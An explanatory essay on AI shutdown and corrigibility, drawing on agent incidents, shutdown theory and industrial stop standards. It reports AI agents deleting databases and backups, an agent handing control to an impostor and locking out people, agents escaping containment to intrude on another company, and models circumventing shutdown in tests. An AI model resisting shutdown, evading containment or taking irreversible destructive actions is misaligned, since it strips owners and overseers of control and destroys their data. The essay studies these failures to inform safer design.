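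Ash followed the impostor's instructions and deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings, character description and records of its interactions with people. The impostor also renamed the agent and changed who had administrative access to it. Shapira and colleagues call this a full compromise of the agent's identity and governance.

Chris still had some control, because in this set-up an agent's owner also controls the machine it runs on. The agent could not give that control away in a chat, because the owner's access to the machine does not go through the agent. An owner who could reach an agent only by talking to it would not have had this access.

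Putting the owner's ID number in the agent's permanent instructions would help on Discord, but Shapira and colleagues point out that an agent that works across many services may not find an equally stable identifier on all of them.

Ash also damaged its owner's property without any impersonation. A researcher who was not its owner asked it to delete an e-mail containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting single messages, so it offered to reset its whole e-mail set-up and did so after receiving confirmation. The reset left the message on the mail provider's server but cut Ash off from its e-mail, and Chris had to reinstall the software by hand.

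In another case, a researcher persuaded Ash to adopt a "constitution" stored in a document that the researcher could edit. The researcher later added a list of banned members, and Ash removed the people on it, including some of the researchers, from the Discord server. The agent locked them out by following rules it had accepted as legitimate.

Chris could still override the agent, Ash, when he spoke to it directly. A researcher had spent over an hour pressing Ash to leave the server, using accusations about privacy, and Ash had agreed and begun turning other users away. Chris told Ash that the server was its own and that it should kick out anyone who wanted it gone, and Ash immediately agreed to stay. Strangers can exploit the same obedience that makes such an agent easy to correct.

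### Deleted data and deleted backups

People can still have every password to a system and be unable to restore it. Waghmare and Sufi's first requirement for exact restoration was a full record of the system's earlier state, and several AI agents reportedly destroyed such records during 2026.

In the best-known case, from April, an agent in the programming tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds, according to Mallett (2026) in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*. Tom Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, names the company as PocketOS and adds that the agent found an access key in the code it was scanning, used it to reach the live database, and also deleted the backups. Smith's blog post appeared months later, so the detail about the backups needs better evidence.

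In July, according to the Russian site SecurityLab, Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and the backups restored only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary copy. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* covers a third mix-up. Junctions are folders that point to other folders, so a program clearing out one place can erase files in another. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes television producers who reportedly lost months of editing after an agent got access to their production server.

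If no other copy exists, such a state is outside B, and no control would bring the data back. The company needs to have already made a backup that the agent's credentials don't allow it to delete. If the same key allows deletion of both the database and its backups, the backups don't protect the data from an agent that has the key. Facebook's emergency network had a similar weakness, since it was down at the same time as the network it was meant to back up.

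### Accident, obedience and resistance

These cases have different causes, and the causes call for different safeguards.

| Cause of the lockout | Example | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Accident: neither the people nor the system aimed at the loss | Amazon's clean-up deleted the plan in use | Checks immediately before a destructive step, and a separate way in |
| Excessive obedience: the agent carries out a harmful request that it should have refused or referred to its owner | Ash handed control to an impostor | Proof of who is asking, and limits on what any request can do |
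| Deliberate resistance: the system acts in order to avoid correction | Seen in tests | Controls that the system cannot reach or alter |

In almost every case in this section, the system locked people out by accident or because it was following instructions. Researchers have also found in controlled tests that some models interfere with their own shutdown. A model might do this simply because it can't finish a task once someone switches it off.

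*The Law of Stop* recounts the closest thing to such a lockout outside a laboratory, an incident in July 2026. During a test with reduced safeguards, about 1,200 OpenAI agents got around the barriers meant to isolate them from one another and reached the open internet. About 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI took four days to trace it to its own agents. The agents worked at evading containment, but investigators concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the program that graded them worked, which is different from trying to prevent a shutdown.

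The three causes can look alike from outside. When an agent reset its own e-mail and called the reset "nuclear", a person had pushed for the deletion and twice approved the reset, according to the chat log. It is easy to read intent into dramatic cases like this one.

One case proves that a lockout can happen, and Shapira and colleagues say they set out to find such cases, not to estimate failure rates. Several researchers tried to impersonate the owner and failed before one succeeded, and the paper does not record every failed attempt. News reports of deleted data have the same gap as the list of robotaxi incidents, because they omit agents that had similar permissions and deleted nothing.

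*Vending-Bench* has a known number of runs, but only five per model, and no one was there to step in. Amazon's flaw probably affected an extremely small share of updates, since it required an unusual delay to coincide with a clean-up in a system that updates its records constantly. It still caused disruption that lasted most of a day, so a low failure rate per action is not very reassuring when a system performs that action all day.

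## Does a system that accepts correction always leave a way out?

Accepting correction does not guarantee a way out. Corrigibility can keep a system from closing off an override, but it cannot add one that the designers left out, and it does not make the stopped state safe. The taxi at the dark junction could be perfectly corrigible and still block the road. It would obey any instruction it received, but its link is down and the police officer beside it may have no way to instruct it.

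Most of the theory is about far more capable systems, which might deliberately interfere with their own shutdown. Its models are so simple that the assumptions behind each guarantee are easy to see, and several guarantees assume that the system is safe to switch off.

### The four conditions

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set out four conditions. A corrigible system:

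1. tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
2. does not try to manipulate or deceive them;
3. tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons if they break, or at least notifies the programmers;
4. preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new subsystems.

Much of the later work focuses on whether an agent will shut down on request and leaves out repair and preservation. But these two conditions matter most for stuck states, because most of the software lockouts in the previous section involved no refusal. The agent that tidied up the permissions, for instance, broke the fourth condition. A system that met the third would notice that an emergency connection had failed and report the failure before anyone needed the connection.

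It is hard to specify how much effort these two conditions should demand. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent told to preserve its shutdown behaviour no matter what might use valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. All four conditions also depend on the system being able to tell who its programmers are. Ash could not do this when an impostor took its owner's name.

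None of the four covers the situation a shutdown leaves everyone else in. Soares and colleagues raise this near the end of their paper, using the example of an agent that has started constructing a building. If the agent drops control of its heavy machinery as soon as someone presses the button, it may endanger people nearby. If it first takes down everything it has built, parts of the agent have to keep running for hours or days. They leave the definition of "shut down" as an open problem.

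### Why an agent might remove an override

An agent told to fetch coffee can't fetch it once someone has switched it off, so disabling the switch helps it do what it was told. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves a general version of this argument. An agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Each choice changes only the probability of a press. By his first theorem, an agent that prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed will reliably choose prevention, and an agent that prefers the opposite outcome will reliably try to cause a press. ("Prefers" describes how the agent chooses and implies nothing about feelings.)

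Suppose the agent rates staying on at 10 and being off at 0, and people will press the off button with probability 0.3. Leaving the button alone is then worth 7 to the agent. Tampering with it is worth 9 if that cuts the probability to 0.1.

The theorem doesn't need numerical values like these, but it needs six assumptions. For each one, the last column gives Thornley's view of what would happen if designers built an agent that violated it.

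| Assumption | Meaning | If designers dropped it |
|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | Which of two options the agent prefers does not depend on what else is available | Some promise, but the known method fails in other ways |
| Backward Induction | The agent predicts its own next choice and plans accordingly | The agent would not think even one step ahead |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | The agent may have preferences about the button's state, but has none about having tampered with it | An aversion to tampering could help, but nobody could be confident that it was strong and general enough |
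| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Moving probability between outcomes the agent rates equally makes no difference to it | Perhaps feasible, but unlikely to help |
| Transitivity | An agent that ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, ranks X at least as high as Z | Perhaps feasible, but unlikely to help |
| Better Chances | The agent prefers a higher chance of the outcome it prefers | The agent could not act sensibly under uncertainty |

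The theorem does not apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but Thornley's second theorem suggests that useful agents will seldom lack one. In his example, an agent discovers between zero and five facts, in either a short run or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. This gives 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long one. If the agent can always rank two outcomes or rate them equal, it can lack a preference in at most six of those pairs. In the remaining pairs, at least 30, it prefers either that the button be pressed or that it not be. A third theorem shows that patient agents will accept a loss now to influence the button later.

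Designers could try to make the agent indifferent to the button by compensating it. When someone presses the button, the agent receives what it would have expected to gain if nobody had. Soares and colleagues examined this method, taken from Stuart Armstrong's work, and found that it fails the fourth condition. In their example, an agent writes the control software for machinery on a building site. In the invented numbers below, making the cranes obey the shutdown button takes extra work, which lowers the agent's score by one point.

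| | Cranes ignore the button | Cranes obey the button |
|---|---|---|
| Value if nobody presses it | 100 | 99 |
| Value if someone presses it, before compensation | −1,000 | 0 |
| Compensation | 1,100 | 99 |
| Value if someone presses it, after compensation | 100 | 99 |

The agent builds the cranes that ignore the button because the compensation cancels the harm they would do. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens no matter how small the saving or how large the harm. The agent itself still shuts down on command, so it would pass a test of the first condition.

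The method also rewards odd behaviour. Suppose a coin toss will bring the agent 10 for heads and nothing for tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses its shutdown button on tails, it expects 10, because it now stays on only after heads, and the method gives it the same amount for being off. According to *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023), a later variant called causal indifference gives an agent reason to prepare for shutdown and to avoid creating subagents that ignore it, but no reason to keep the person at the button properly informed.

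### What an off-switch is worth

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) model a robot that tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can carry out an action directly, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human either allow it or press the off-switch. They prove that if the human always chooses correctly, the robot never does better by bypassing her, and does strictly better by deferring when it thinks the action might be either good or bad.

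Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and being off is worth 0. Acting directly is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If the human knows which case it is, she allows the good action and stops the bad one. Deferring to her, a simple form of asking for help, is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set the value of being off to 0 "without loss of generality", which is legitimate for their theorem because any scale can be shifted to put its zero there. But setting it to 0 obscures how bad being off might be compared with anything else. The next table keeps the action's values fixed and changes what the human can achieve in the bad case.

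| What the human can do about a bad action | Result in the bad case | Value of deferring |
|---|---|---|
| Switch the system off, safely | 0 | 6 |
| Switch it off, in a harmful place | −15 | 0 |
| Switch it off, in a place as harmful as the action | −20 | −2 |
| Take over and do something useful | +5 | 8 |

With the off state at −15, deferring still beats acting directly, but by only 2 points instead of 8. At −20 the switch adds nothing, and below that an informed person would never press it. The theorem holds in all these cases, because it guarantees only that deferring is no worse than the robot's other options, which may all be poor.

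The value of an off-switch therefore depends on how safe the stopped state is. A takeover control has separate value, which is greatest where stopping is dangerous. It adds 2 points if the system can stop safely and 8 if stopping loses 15. The EU's AI Act requires a stop button to bring high-risk systems to a halt "in a safe state", but *The Law of Stop* observes that such requirements rarely specify what counts as a safe state.

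When being stopped is harmful, the case for deferring to people who make mistakes is also weaker. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not show the toddler an off-switch. They model a person whose mistakes are mostly about unimportant decisions. A cruder model is enough here. It assumes that the person chooses wrongly with the same probability, e, whether the action is good or bad.

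If being off is worth 0, deferring is worth 6 − 14e, where e is the person's error rate. The robot's best alternative is to switch itself off, which is worth 0, so it should defer as long as the person errs less than about 43 percent of the time. If being off is worth −15, deferring is worth −17e and the best alternative is to act, which is worth −2. The robot should then defer only if the person errs less than about 12 percent of the time. A designer who makes the stopped state safer can therefore let less reliable people stop the system.

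### When the system misreads the order

The robot in this game defers because it treats the human's choice as evidence. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asks what happens if a programming error leads a system to misread the evidence. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game, in which a system learns what a person values from how she behaves.)

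In his example, a cautious action is always worth 1 to the human. A risky action is worth 2 in half of all cases and −50 in the other half, and only the human knows which case applies. One system in ten has a sign error, so it rates the −50 outcome at +54. A faulty system calculates that the risky action is worth at least 2, so it takes that action whatever the human orders. In 5 percent of cases, the system is faulty and the risky action is worth −50, which lowers the human's average by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2 to her, so her average is negative whatever she orders.

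Adding a shutdown button doesn't help if the system decides whether to obey, because a faulty system still calculates a higher expected value for continuing. The button does help if the programmers hard-code the system to stop whenever it is ordered to shut down. The human can then order the cautious action first and a shutdown at the next step. A working system scores 1, a faulty one stops at 0, and the average is 0.9. But if the system can take a path on which the button does not work, the faulty one takes it and the average falls below zero again.

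Carey argues that shutdown should depend on as few correct assumptions as possible, such as the correctness of one small, verified module. The off-switch theorem depends on the system's prior beliefs and reward function being right. People need the off switch mostly when one of these is wrong, so his argument is persuasive. The owner's separate access to Ash's machine was a safeguard of this kind.

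However, a verified module ensures only that the system halts. Carey's example, like the off-switch game, assigns shutdown a value of 0. If a faulty system stopped in a state worth −15, the same orders would have an average value of −0.6 instead of 0.9.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) notes a further condition, which it credits to the off-switch paper. If the robot can get the same information from another source, it may do better to disable the switch, get the information, and then decide. A person at the switch would therefore be in a weak position if the robot valued her only for that information.

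### A guarantee with three conditions

Carey and Everitt bring the human into the definition. They call a system "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

- *Obedience:* when the human requests shutdown, the system and any subagents it has created shut down.
- *Vigilance:* the system ensures that the human requests shutdown whenever, on the information she has, shutting down would be better than carrying on.
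- *Caution:* shutting the system down has an expected value of at least zero for the human, where zero is a neutral result.

Such a system is provably beneficial, meaning that its expected value for the human is never negative. When shutdown would be better, a vigilant human asks for it and an obedient system complies. In all other cases, the result is at least as good as shutdown. The human therefore does at least as well as if the system had always shut down, and a cautious system ensures that the expected value of shutting down is at least zero.

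In the first section's terms, obedience keeps the human's action available, and caution requires that action to lead to an acceptable outcome. Carey and Everitt added caution because a system could otherwise make itself so indispensable that a vigilant person would never have reason to switch it off.

But caution is an average over everything that might happen. If 99 stops in 100 are worth +1 and the other is worth −50, the average is +0.49 and the system counts as cautious. A fleet of cars that occasionally stop on railway lines could therefore meet the definition if most of their stops went well. For vehicles, it would make more sense to require caution in each kind of place where they might stop, though that requirement is much harder to meet.

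Carey and Everitt acknowledge that vigilance also requires constant supervision, which may be impractical. Vigilance depends on both the system and the human, so the same car could be shutdown instructable with an attentive operator but not with one who has 200 other cars waiting. Waymo's remote staff could not meet such a standard during the San Francisco blackout, even though no one had made the cars disobey instructions.

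The definition also leaves room for some manipulation. A system could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, as long as the good outweighed the harm. Carey and Everitt wrote in 2023 that no existing algorithm gave systems an incentive to accept correction across plausible toy examples. They proposed a new algorithm, but using it would require a workable approximation of vigilance and caution, both of which depend on what people value.

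### Absolute priority for stop commands

Designers might instead give a system a fixed bonus for obeying a stop command. If the bonus is 100 and each task that the system could finish by ignoring the command is worth 30, it will obey with three tasks left and disobey with four. A larger bonus only raises the number of tasks needed before the system disobeys. An infinite bonus gives every obedient option the same infinite value, so the system can no longer rank useful work above useless work.

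Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, propose a ranking in place of a bonus. The system first compares its options by whether they comply with the human's instruction about shutdown, and considers the task only to break ties. This ranking is called lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter and then the second. No number of finished tasks can outweigh a stop command. If the human wants the system to stay on, shutting itself down ranks below every option that keeps it running, so it has no reason to cause its own shutdown either.

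*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses a similar ranking but addresses the neglected fourth condition more directly, with a separate term for whether the off-switch still works. It also proves that corrigibility and net benefit to people are logically independent, so a system can have either without the other. *Absolutist AI* (2023), which considers absolute constraints as a route to corrigibility, concedes that a system will be motivated to find loopholes in its duties.

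Giving stop commands absolute priority makes the stopped state matter more, because nothing can outweigh a command given in the wrong place. Suppose a frightened passenger orders a taxi to stop while it is crossing a railway line. A system with this priority stops on the rails even if a train is approaching. Benavoli and colleagues assume that preferences about stopping and preferences about the task are independent of each other, since a stop command serves as an emergency stop. That assumption is false on a railway line, because the harm done by stopping depends on what the system was doing at the time.

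Their answer is that when a system stops, "we only need to ensure that the surrounding infrastructure can handle" the transition. When an aircraft's autopilot shuts off, a qualified pilot takes over, and a system with no such person available has to enter a fail-safe state. For an aircraft, the infrastructure is a cockpit with takeover controls and a trained pilot. The Cybercab's designers removed the equivalent, so "only" understates the task for that car, where handling the transition is most of the work.

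Benavoli and colleagues leave implementing the ranking to future work. They also acknowledge that the guarantees of the off-switch game no longer hold if the human and the system have different beliefs about the world. This is usually the case for a remote assistant, who may not know what is happening around the corner.

### Making shutdown the goal

All of these designs need a person to recognise when the system should be stopped and then stop it. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, doubts that people will reliably do either, since a powerful AI may be hard to assess and its benefits hard to give up. He considers giving an AI the primary goal of being shut down, with useful work as its second choice.

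The AI runs inside two sandboxes, or restricted computing environments, one inside the other, with a simple shutdown button between them. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that an AI with any worrying capability can also escape it and reach the button. For example, the designers could set up a website that shuts the AI down if the AI visits it once. An AI that gained unrestricted access to the web could then immediately achieve its goal of being shut down, and would have no need to use that access for anything else. A less capable AI can't reach the button, so it keeps working.

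Goldstein and Robinson (2024) had made a similar proposal in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, which is to build AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down. They argue that this approach creates trip wires for dangerous capabilities. They also think it can overcome an objection from Soares and colleagues that such an AI would manipulate people into shutting it down, perhaps by deliberately doing harm.

Conitzer sketches an informal proof that his method would keep people from ever creating a dangerously capable AI. It needs four assumptions:

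- For every dangerous combination of capabilities, some weaker combination is enough to leave the inner sandbox.
- Developers test an AI at that intermediate stage before they try anything stronger.
- That AI does leave immediately and press the button.
- People then stop building stronger ones.

He calls these strong assumptions and offers the proof mainly to show how much could go wrong. For instance, if developers respond to each shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox, the safety valve becomes pointless.

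In Conitzer's most worrying scenario for people who rely on the system, the shutdown works. An AI fails to reach the button for years, and people come to depend on it, possibly for their survival. Then it finds a way out and switches itself off. Nobody has resisted correction and nothing has malfunctioned, but the stopped state could still be unrecoverable. People might go back to an older, less capable AI, unless the escape relied on something new in the world, such as a widely publicised discovery, that would let the older AI out too. Conitzer suggests using puzzles that an AI either solves right away or never solves, which should make a late shutdown less likely. Keeping some means of running essential services without the AI would be safer still.

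### Is shutdown really so difficult?

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the case for shutdown difficulty is weaker than it looks. He focuses on agents whose actions would lead to existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably permanent, and sets aside the conditions about repair and preservation.

Thorstad responds to Thornley's first theorem with an example about walking his dog. The dog picks up something it shouldn't eat and would prefer to eat it, but drops it when told to. Likewise, an agent may generally prefer to stay on and still prefer to shut down once somebody has asked. An urgent request is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, and an agent that gives weight to human preferences has a further reason to comply. The theorem covers an agent that nobody has asked to do anything. Thorstad says that to predict catastrophe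 from it, one has to assume that agents will be badly confused about human preferences, or largely unconcerned with them, even after an emphatic warning.

He is also unconvinced by experiments. Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger their shutdown. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got around the shutdown between 88 and 95 percent of the time. An instruction to comply cut this to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over any other instruction cut its rate to 2 percent. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply.

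Thorstad attributes this mostly to unclear instructions, in a single task where disobedience harmed nobody. That seems fair for most of the results, but Benavoli and colleagues report a detail from the same experiment that fits less well. Most of the models resisted shutdown more often when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. Developers intend the system prompt to take precedence, so the instruction should have worked better there. The experiment tested 2025 models, which newer ones have since replaced.

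Carey's faulty system partly answers the argument from the dog. It receives the shutdown order and keeps running, because the error that makes it dangerous also distorts how it interprets the order. Thorstad can reply that this kind of confusion is one of the extra assumptions that someone has to defend. That is a reasonable point about the likelihood of catastrophe, but anyone designing an off-switch has to make the assumption anyway, because the switch is there for when the system has gone wrong. Thorstad also notes that the philosopher Sven Neth has challenged the off-switch argument.

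The disagreement is largely about whether deference learned in training carries over to unfamiliar situations. Thorstad is optimistic, reasoning that a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one. *The Veto Variable*, which treats human override as a cost that agents will tend to avoid, concedes that its conjecture holds only where such training fails to generalise.

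His argument is less reassuring about ordinary stuck states. A request to halt a routine clean-up of accounts is weak evidence that a catastrophe is coming, so the agent has less reason to change its plans. An agent that has already removed the administrator's role by accident may never receive the request.

Thorstad's second objection is that the proposed solutions make agents perform worse. Cullen and colleagues, building on Thornley's work, trained agents in small grid worlds to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent gains nothing by delaying its shutdown, so it should not resist. But suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short run, or 100 coins if it first presses a button that postpones shutdown. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects 100. A perfectly neutral one chooses each length half the time and averages 50.5, and the loss grows with the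 number of coins. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this loss and accept it for the sake of safer shutdown behaviour.

Training an agent this way could also make it less safe. The agent would have no preference between shutting down now on a railway crossing and shutting down ten seconds later on the far side, because the two runs have different lengths.

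## When is stopping safe, and who may restart the system?

Stopping is safe when nothing important depends on the system continuing to run. Engineers call a system *fail-safe* if a failure puts it into a safe state, one it can stay in without unacceptable harm. For a road vehicle, that state is called the minimal risk condition. A *fail-operational* system has to keep working after a failure because it cannot easily reach a safe state. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so designers give it several flight computers and let the others carry on if one fails.

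Driverless cars need both properties at different moments. A car on a motorway has to be able to steer and brake until it reaches the shoulder, and it can switch off safely only after that. In Smith's deer-strike case, the car had lost the sensors it needed to get there, so it stopped in its lane.

Designers often make a system fail-safe by giving a loss of power the same effect as a stop command. The Cybercab's parking brake works this way. But some systems need power to stay stopped. *The Law of Stop*, by the legal scholar Oren Perez, recounts a fatal example. On the evening of July 5, 2013, a railway engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. He applied too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also relied on air brakes supplied by a running locomotive. That locomotive caught fire during the night. Firefighters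 shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, following the railway's instructions, and the air pressure slowly leaked away. Shortly before 1 a.m. the train began to roll. It derailed in the centre of the town, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

The train was already stopped when the firefighters arrived, and they turned off part of what was holding it in place. So before calling a state safe, a designer has to check what must keep running for it to stay safe, and for how long.

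### What machinery standards require

Factory engineers have worked on this problem much longer than carmakers have. IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories.

| Category | How the machine stops | Power to the motors afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The controls cut power immediately | Off |
| 1 | The machine brakes under control, and then the controls cut power | Off |
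| 2 | The machine brakes under control | On |

Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* describes category 0 as an uncontrolled stop. A heavy wheel may keep spinning after it loses power, whereas in category 1 the motor can slow the wheel before the power is cut. In category 2, a robot arm also keeps to its planned path while it slows down, according to Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*. But the motors stay powered, so a software fault could set the machine moving again. wenglor's *Stop Category* says that category 2 may be used only to change operating mode, not to shut down a machine when there is danger. A robotaxi waiting at a dark junction with its motor ready is in much the same condition as a machine after a category 2 stop.

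ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), known as ISO 13850, sets the rules for emergency stops. A single human action must be enough to trigger the stop, which must work at all times and override every other operation of the machine. It must not interfere with other protections, such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people, or create new hazards. The design must also let a person decide to press the button without having to consider what will happen next. This rule is especially demanding because the designer must work out the effects in advance for every moment at which someone might press it.

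Some machines can't meet these conditions. ISO 13850 does not apply where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. Under ISO 12100, the general standard on machine design, the designer should question whether an emergency stop is the best solution if the machine cannot stop quickly without creating further hazards. Standards Malaysia's *Safety of machinery* (2012) reproduces the ISO 12100 passage word for word.

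An emergency stop can also trap someone, for example by stopping a press while it is holding a worker's arm. ISO 12100 lists measures for escape and rescue, including ways to move some parts by hand after the stop, ways to reverse them, and a means of calling for help. These are examples of what the measures "may consist" of, so the passage does not oblige a designer to provide any particular one. The European Union's machinery regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), has a separate heading for the risk of being trapped in a machine.

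A way to move a machine part by hand or reverse it is a takeover control. Machine designers therefore already accept that a stop control may not be enough. The Cybercab has some equivalents, including the mechanical door release and the procedure for pushing the car.

### Escalators, chemical plants, railways and agents

Perez distinguishes four types of stop, and each makes a different demand on the people who carry it out.

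An escalator is the simple case, since anyone can see the danger and anyone may press the stop button, but people may still fail to press it. On February 27, 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding people to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. Needless stops are also a risk, because they can throw riders off balance. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its buttons because it feared pranksters would press them.

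At a chemical plant, an abrupt stop can cause the accident it was meant to prevent. Suppose the chemicals in a reactor give off heat as they react, and a pump circulates water to cool them. If someone cuts all the power, the pump stops but the reaction continues. The chemicals get hotter, which makes them react faster and give off still more heat. Pressure rises until a relief valve opens or the vessel bursts, and either could release toxic gas. To stop safely, the operators might cut off the supply of raw material and keep the pump running until the reaction dies down.

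Shutting a system down safely takes training, so US law reserves emergency shutdown for "qualified operators". The worker who notices the danger may not be one of them. After a fire in 2012, California partly addressed this problem by requiring oil refinery employers to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge order one.

A stopped train is an obstacle for the next one. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book required the guard at the rear of a stalled train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, unless he reached a signal box first. On the way he laid detonators, small charges that explode under a wheel, to warn the next driver. The walk takes 15 minutes at three miles an hour, so the full protection was in place only if the next train came later than that. A driver who heard the explosion had to stop, and he had to treat the absence of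 any further signal as a sign of danger.

Railways also limit passengers' power to stop a train. On current British carriages, the passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is standing at a platform. If someone uses it between stations, it alerts the driver, who decides whether to stop there or carry on to the next platform. This suggests how a taxi could respond to the frightened passenger who orders it to stop on a level crossing. It could treat her order as an urgent request and stop at the first safe place beyond the rails.

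But she would have to know that the taxi had received the request. In 2013, smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station in London. Passengers pulled the alarm, saw little or no response and could not open the doors, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track. The alarm had worked as designed, but nobody had told the passengers that it had.

AI agents combine these difficulties, and there is no single place to stop one. The language model only produces text, and an ordinary program turns that text into actions by operating other services. Different companies may run the model and the program on different servers. Perez lists six places where someone could intervene, none of which is sufficient.

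| Where someone intervenes | Who usually controls it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The model's provider | Other systems may still carry out instructions it has already issued |
| Connections to tools and services | The company using the agent | The agent's program may retry or find another route |
| The server running the agent's program | That company or a cloud operator | Someone can start the program again elsewhere |
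| The servers running the model | The model's provider | The agent's program keeps running, with requests already sent |
| The processors | A chip maker or regulator | Export controls cover buying processors, not running them |
| The power supply | A utility or data centre | The cut may damage the logs that would show what happened |

None of these interventions recalls a message or reverses a payment that the agent has already made.

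### Stopping an agent halfway through a job

Suppose an agent is moving 1,000 customer accounts from an old database to a new one, in batches of 100. For each batch, it locks the accounts so nobody can change them, copies them, points the company's website at the new copies, unlocks them, and deletes the old copies. Someone orders the agent to stop just after it copies the fifth batch. At that point, 400 accounts exist only in the new database, 500 exist only in the old one, and the 100 accounts in the fifth batch are in both and locked.

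| Response | State it leaves | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Kill the agent at once | 100 customers locked out, no data lost | Nobody may know which copies are current |
| Finish the batch, then stop | 500 accounts in each database, none locked | A faulty agent damages another 100 accounts |
| Roll everything back | All 1,000 accounts in the old database | Orders placed since the move began may disappear |

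Killing the agent is like a category 0 stop. The damage here is modest because the agent points the website at the new copies before it deletes the old ones. If it deleted the old copies first, a stop between the two steps would leave the website pointing to accounts that no longer existed.

Finishing the batch resembles category 1. It leaves the tidiest result if the agent is working properly and somebody needs to stop it for an unrelated reason, such as urgent maintenance. But if somebody is stopping the agent because it has been garbling records, then an agent allowed to finish will garble another batch and delete the good originals.

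Rolling back takes the most work, though it sounds safest. The agent has already deleted the old copies of 400 accounts, so someone has to copy them back along with every order placed in the meantime. Restoring last night's backup would be quicker but lose those orders. Database software can automatically undo an interrupted group of changes if a programmer has marked them as one transaction, which takes effect either completely or not at all. But an ordinary transaction covers only one database, and this job involves two databases and a website.

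The right choice therefore depends on whether people still trust the agent. If they don't, they should revoke its credentials immediately and have someone else clean up. Telling it to pause while it keeps its credentials would be a category 2 stop, which would leave the agent able to act.

Under the ISO 13850 rule, the person at the button shouldn't have to work any of this out. The designer could make killing the agent tolerable at any moment by keeping the old copies until a person confirms the move, storing the log where the agent can't alter it, and having the locks expire after a few minutes. People could then recover from any intermediate state.

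Refusing to act has similar limits. Anthropic's 2026 constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, contains a few absolute prohibitions and notes that a model can always comply with all of them at once by refusing. This works because each one forbids an action and none requires a result. If one of the rules were to keep customers' accounts available, a model could break it by refusing to continue. The constitution does not treat refusal as automatically safe in other respects, and it says excessive caution has real downsides.

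The guarantee that refusal offers therefore covers only a short list of prohibitions, just as J3016's minimal risk condition covers only the risk of a crash. The effect of refusing also depends on when the agent does it. If it refuses the job at the start, all 1,000 accounts stay where they were, but if it refuses during the fifth batch, it locks 100 customers out.

### How often does anyone stop a harmful AI system?

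Perez looked for an answer in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses that held 1,480 incidents in May 2026. He used 80 of them to develop his coding rules and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, code the other 1,400 independently. He then dropped 187 in which AI was only incidental to the harm. In 972 of the remaining 1,213, about 80 percent, neither a person nor anything else stopped the system.

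That figure includes systems that were withdrawn after the harm was complete, which the coding rules don't count as a stop, so it doesn't mean that four in five harmful systems kept running out of control. In one case, a security robot at a shopping mall collided with a small child, who suffered minor bruising, and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but the incident counts as "no stop". Many harms, including most crashes, are over before anyone can react.

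Built-in technical stops were the rarest kind, accounting for 32 of the 241 stops that did occur. Companies themselves decided on 76, and regulators ordered 58. The rest came from courts and from platform or cloud providers.

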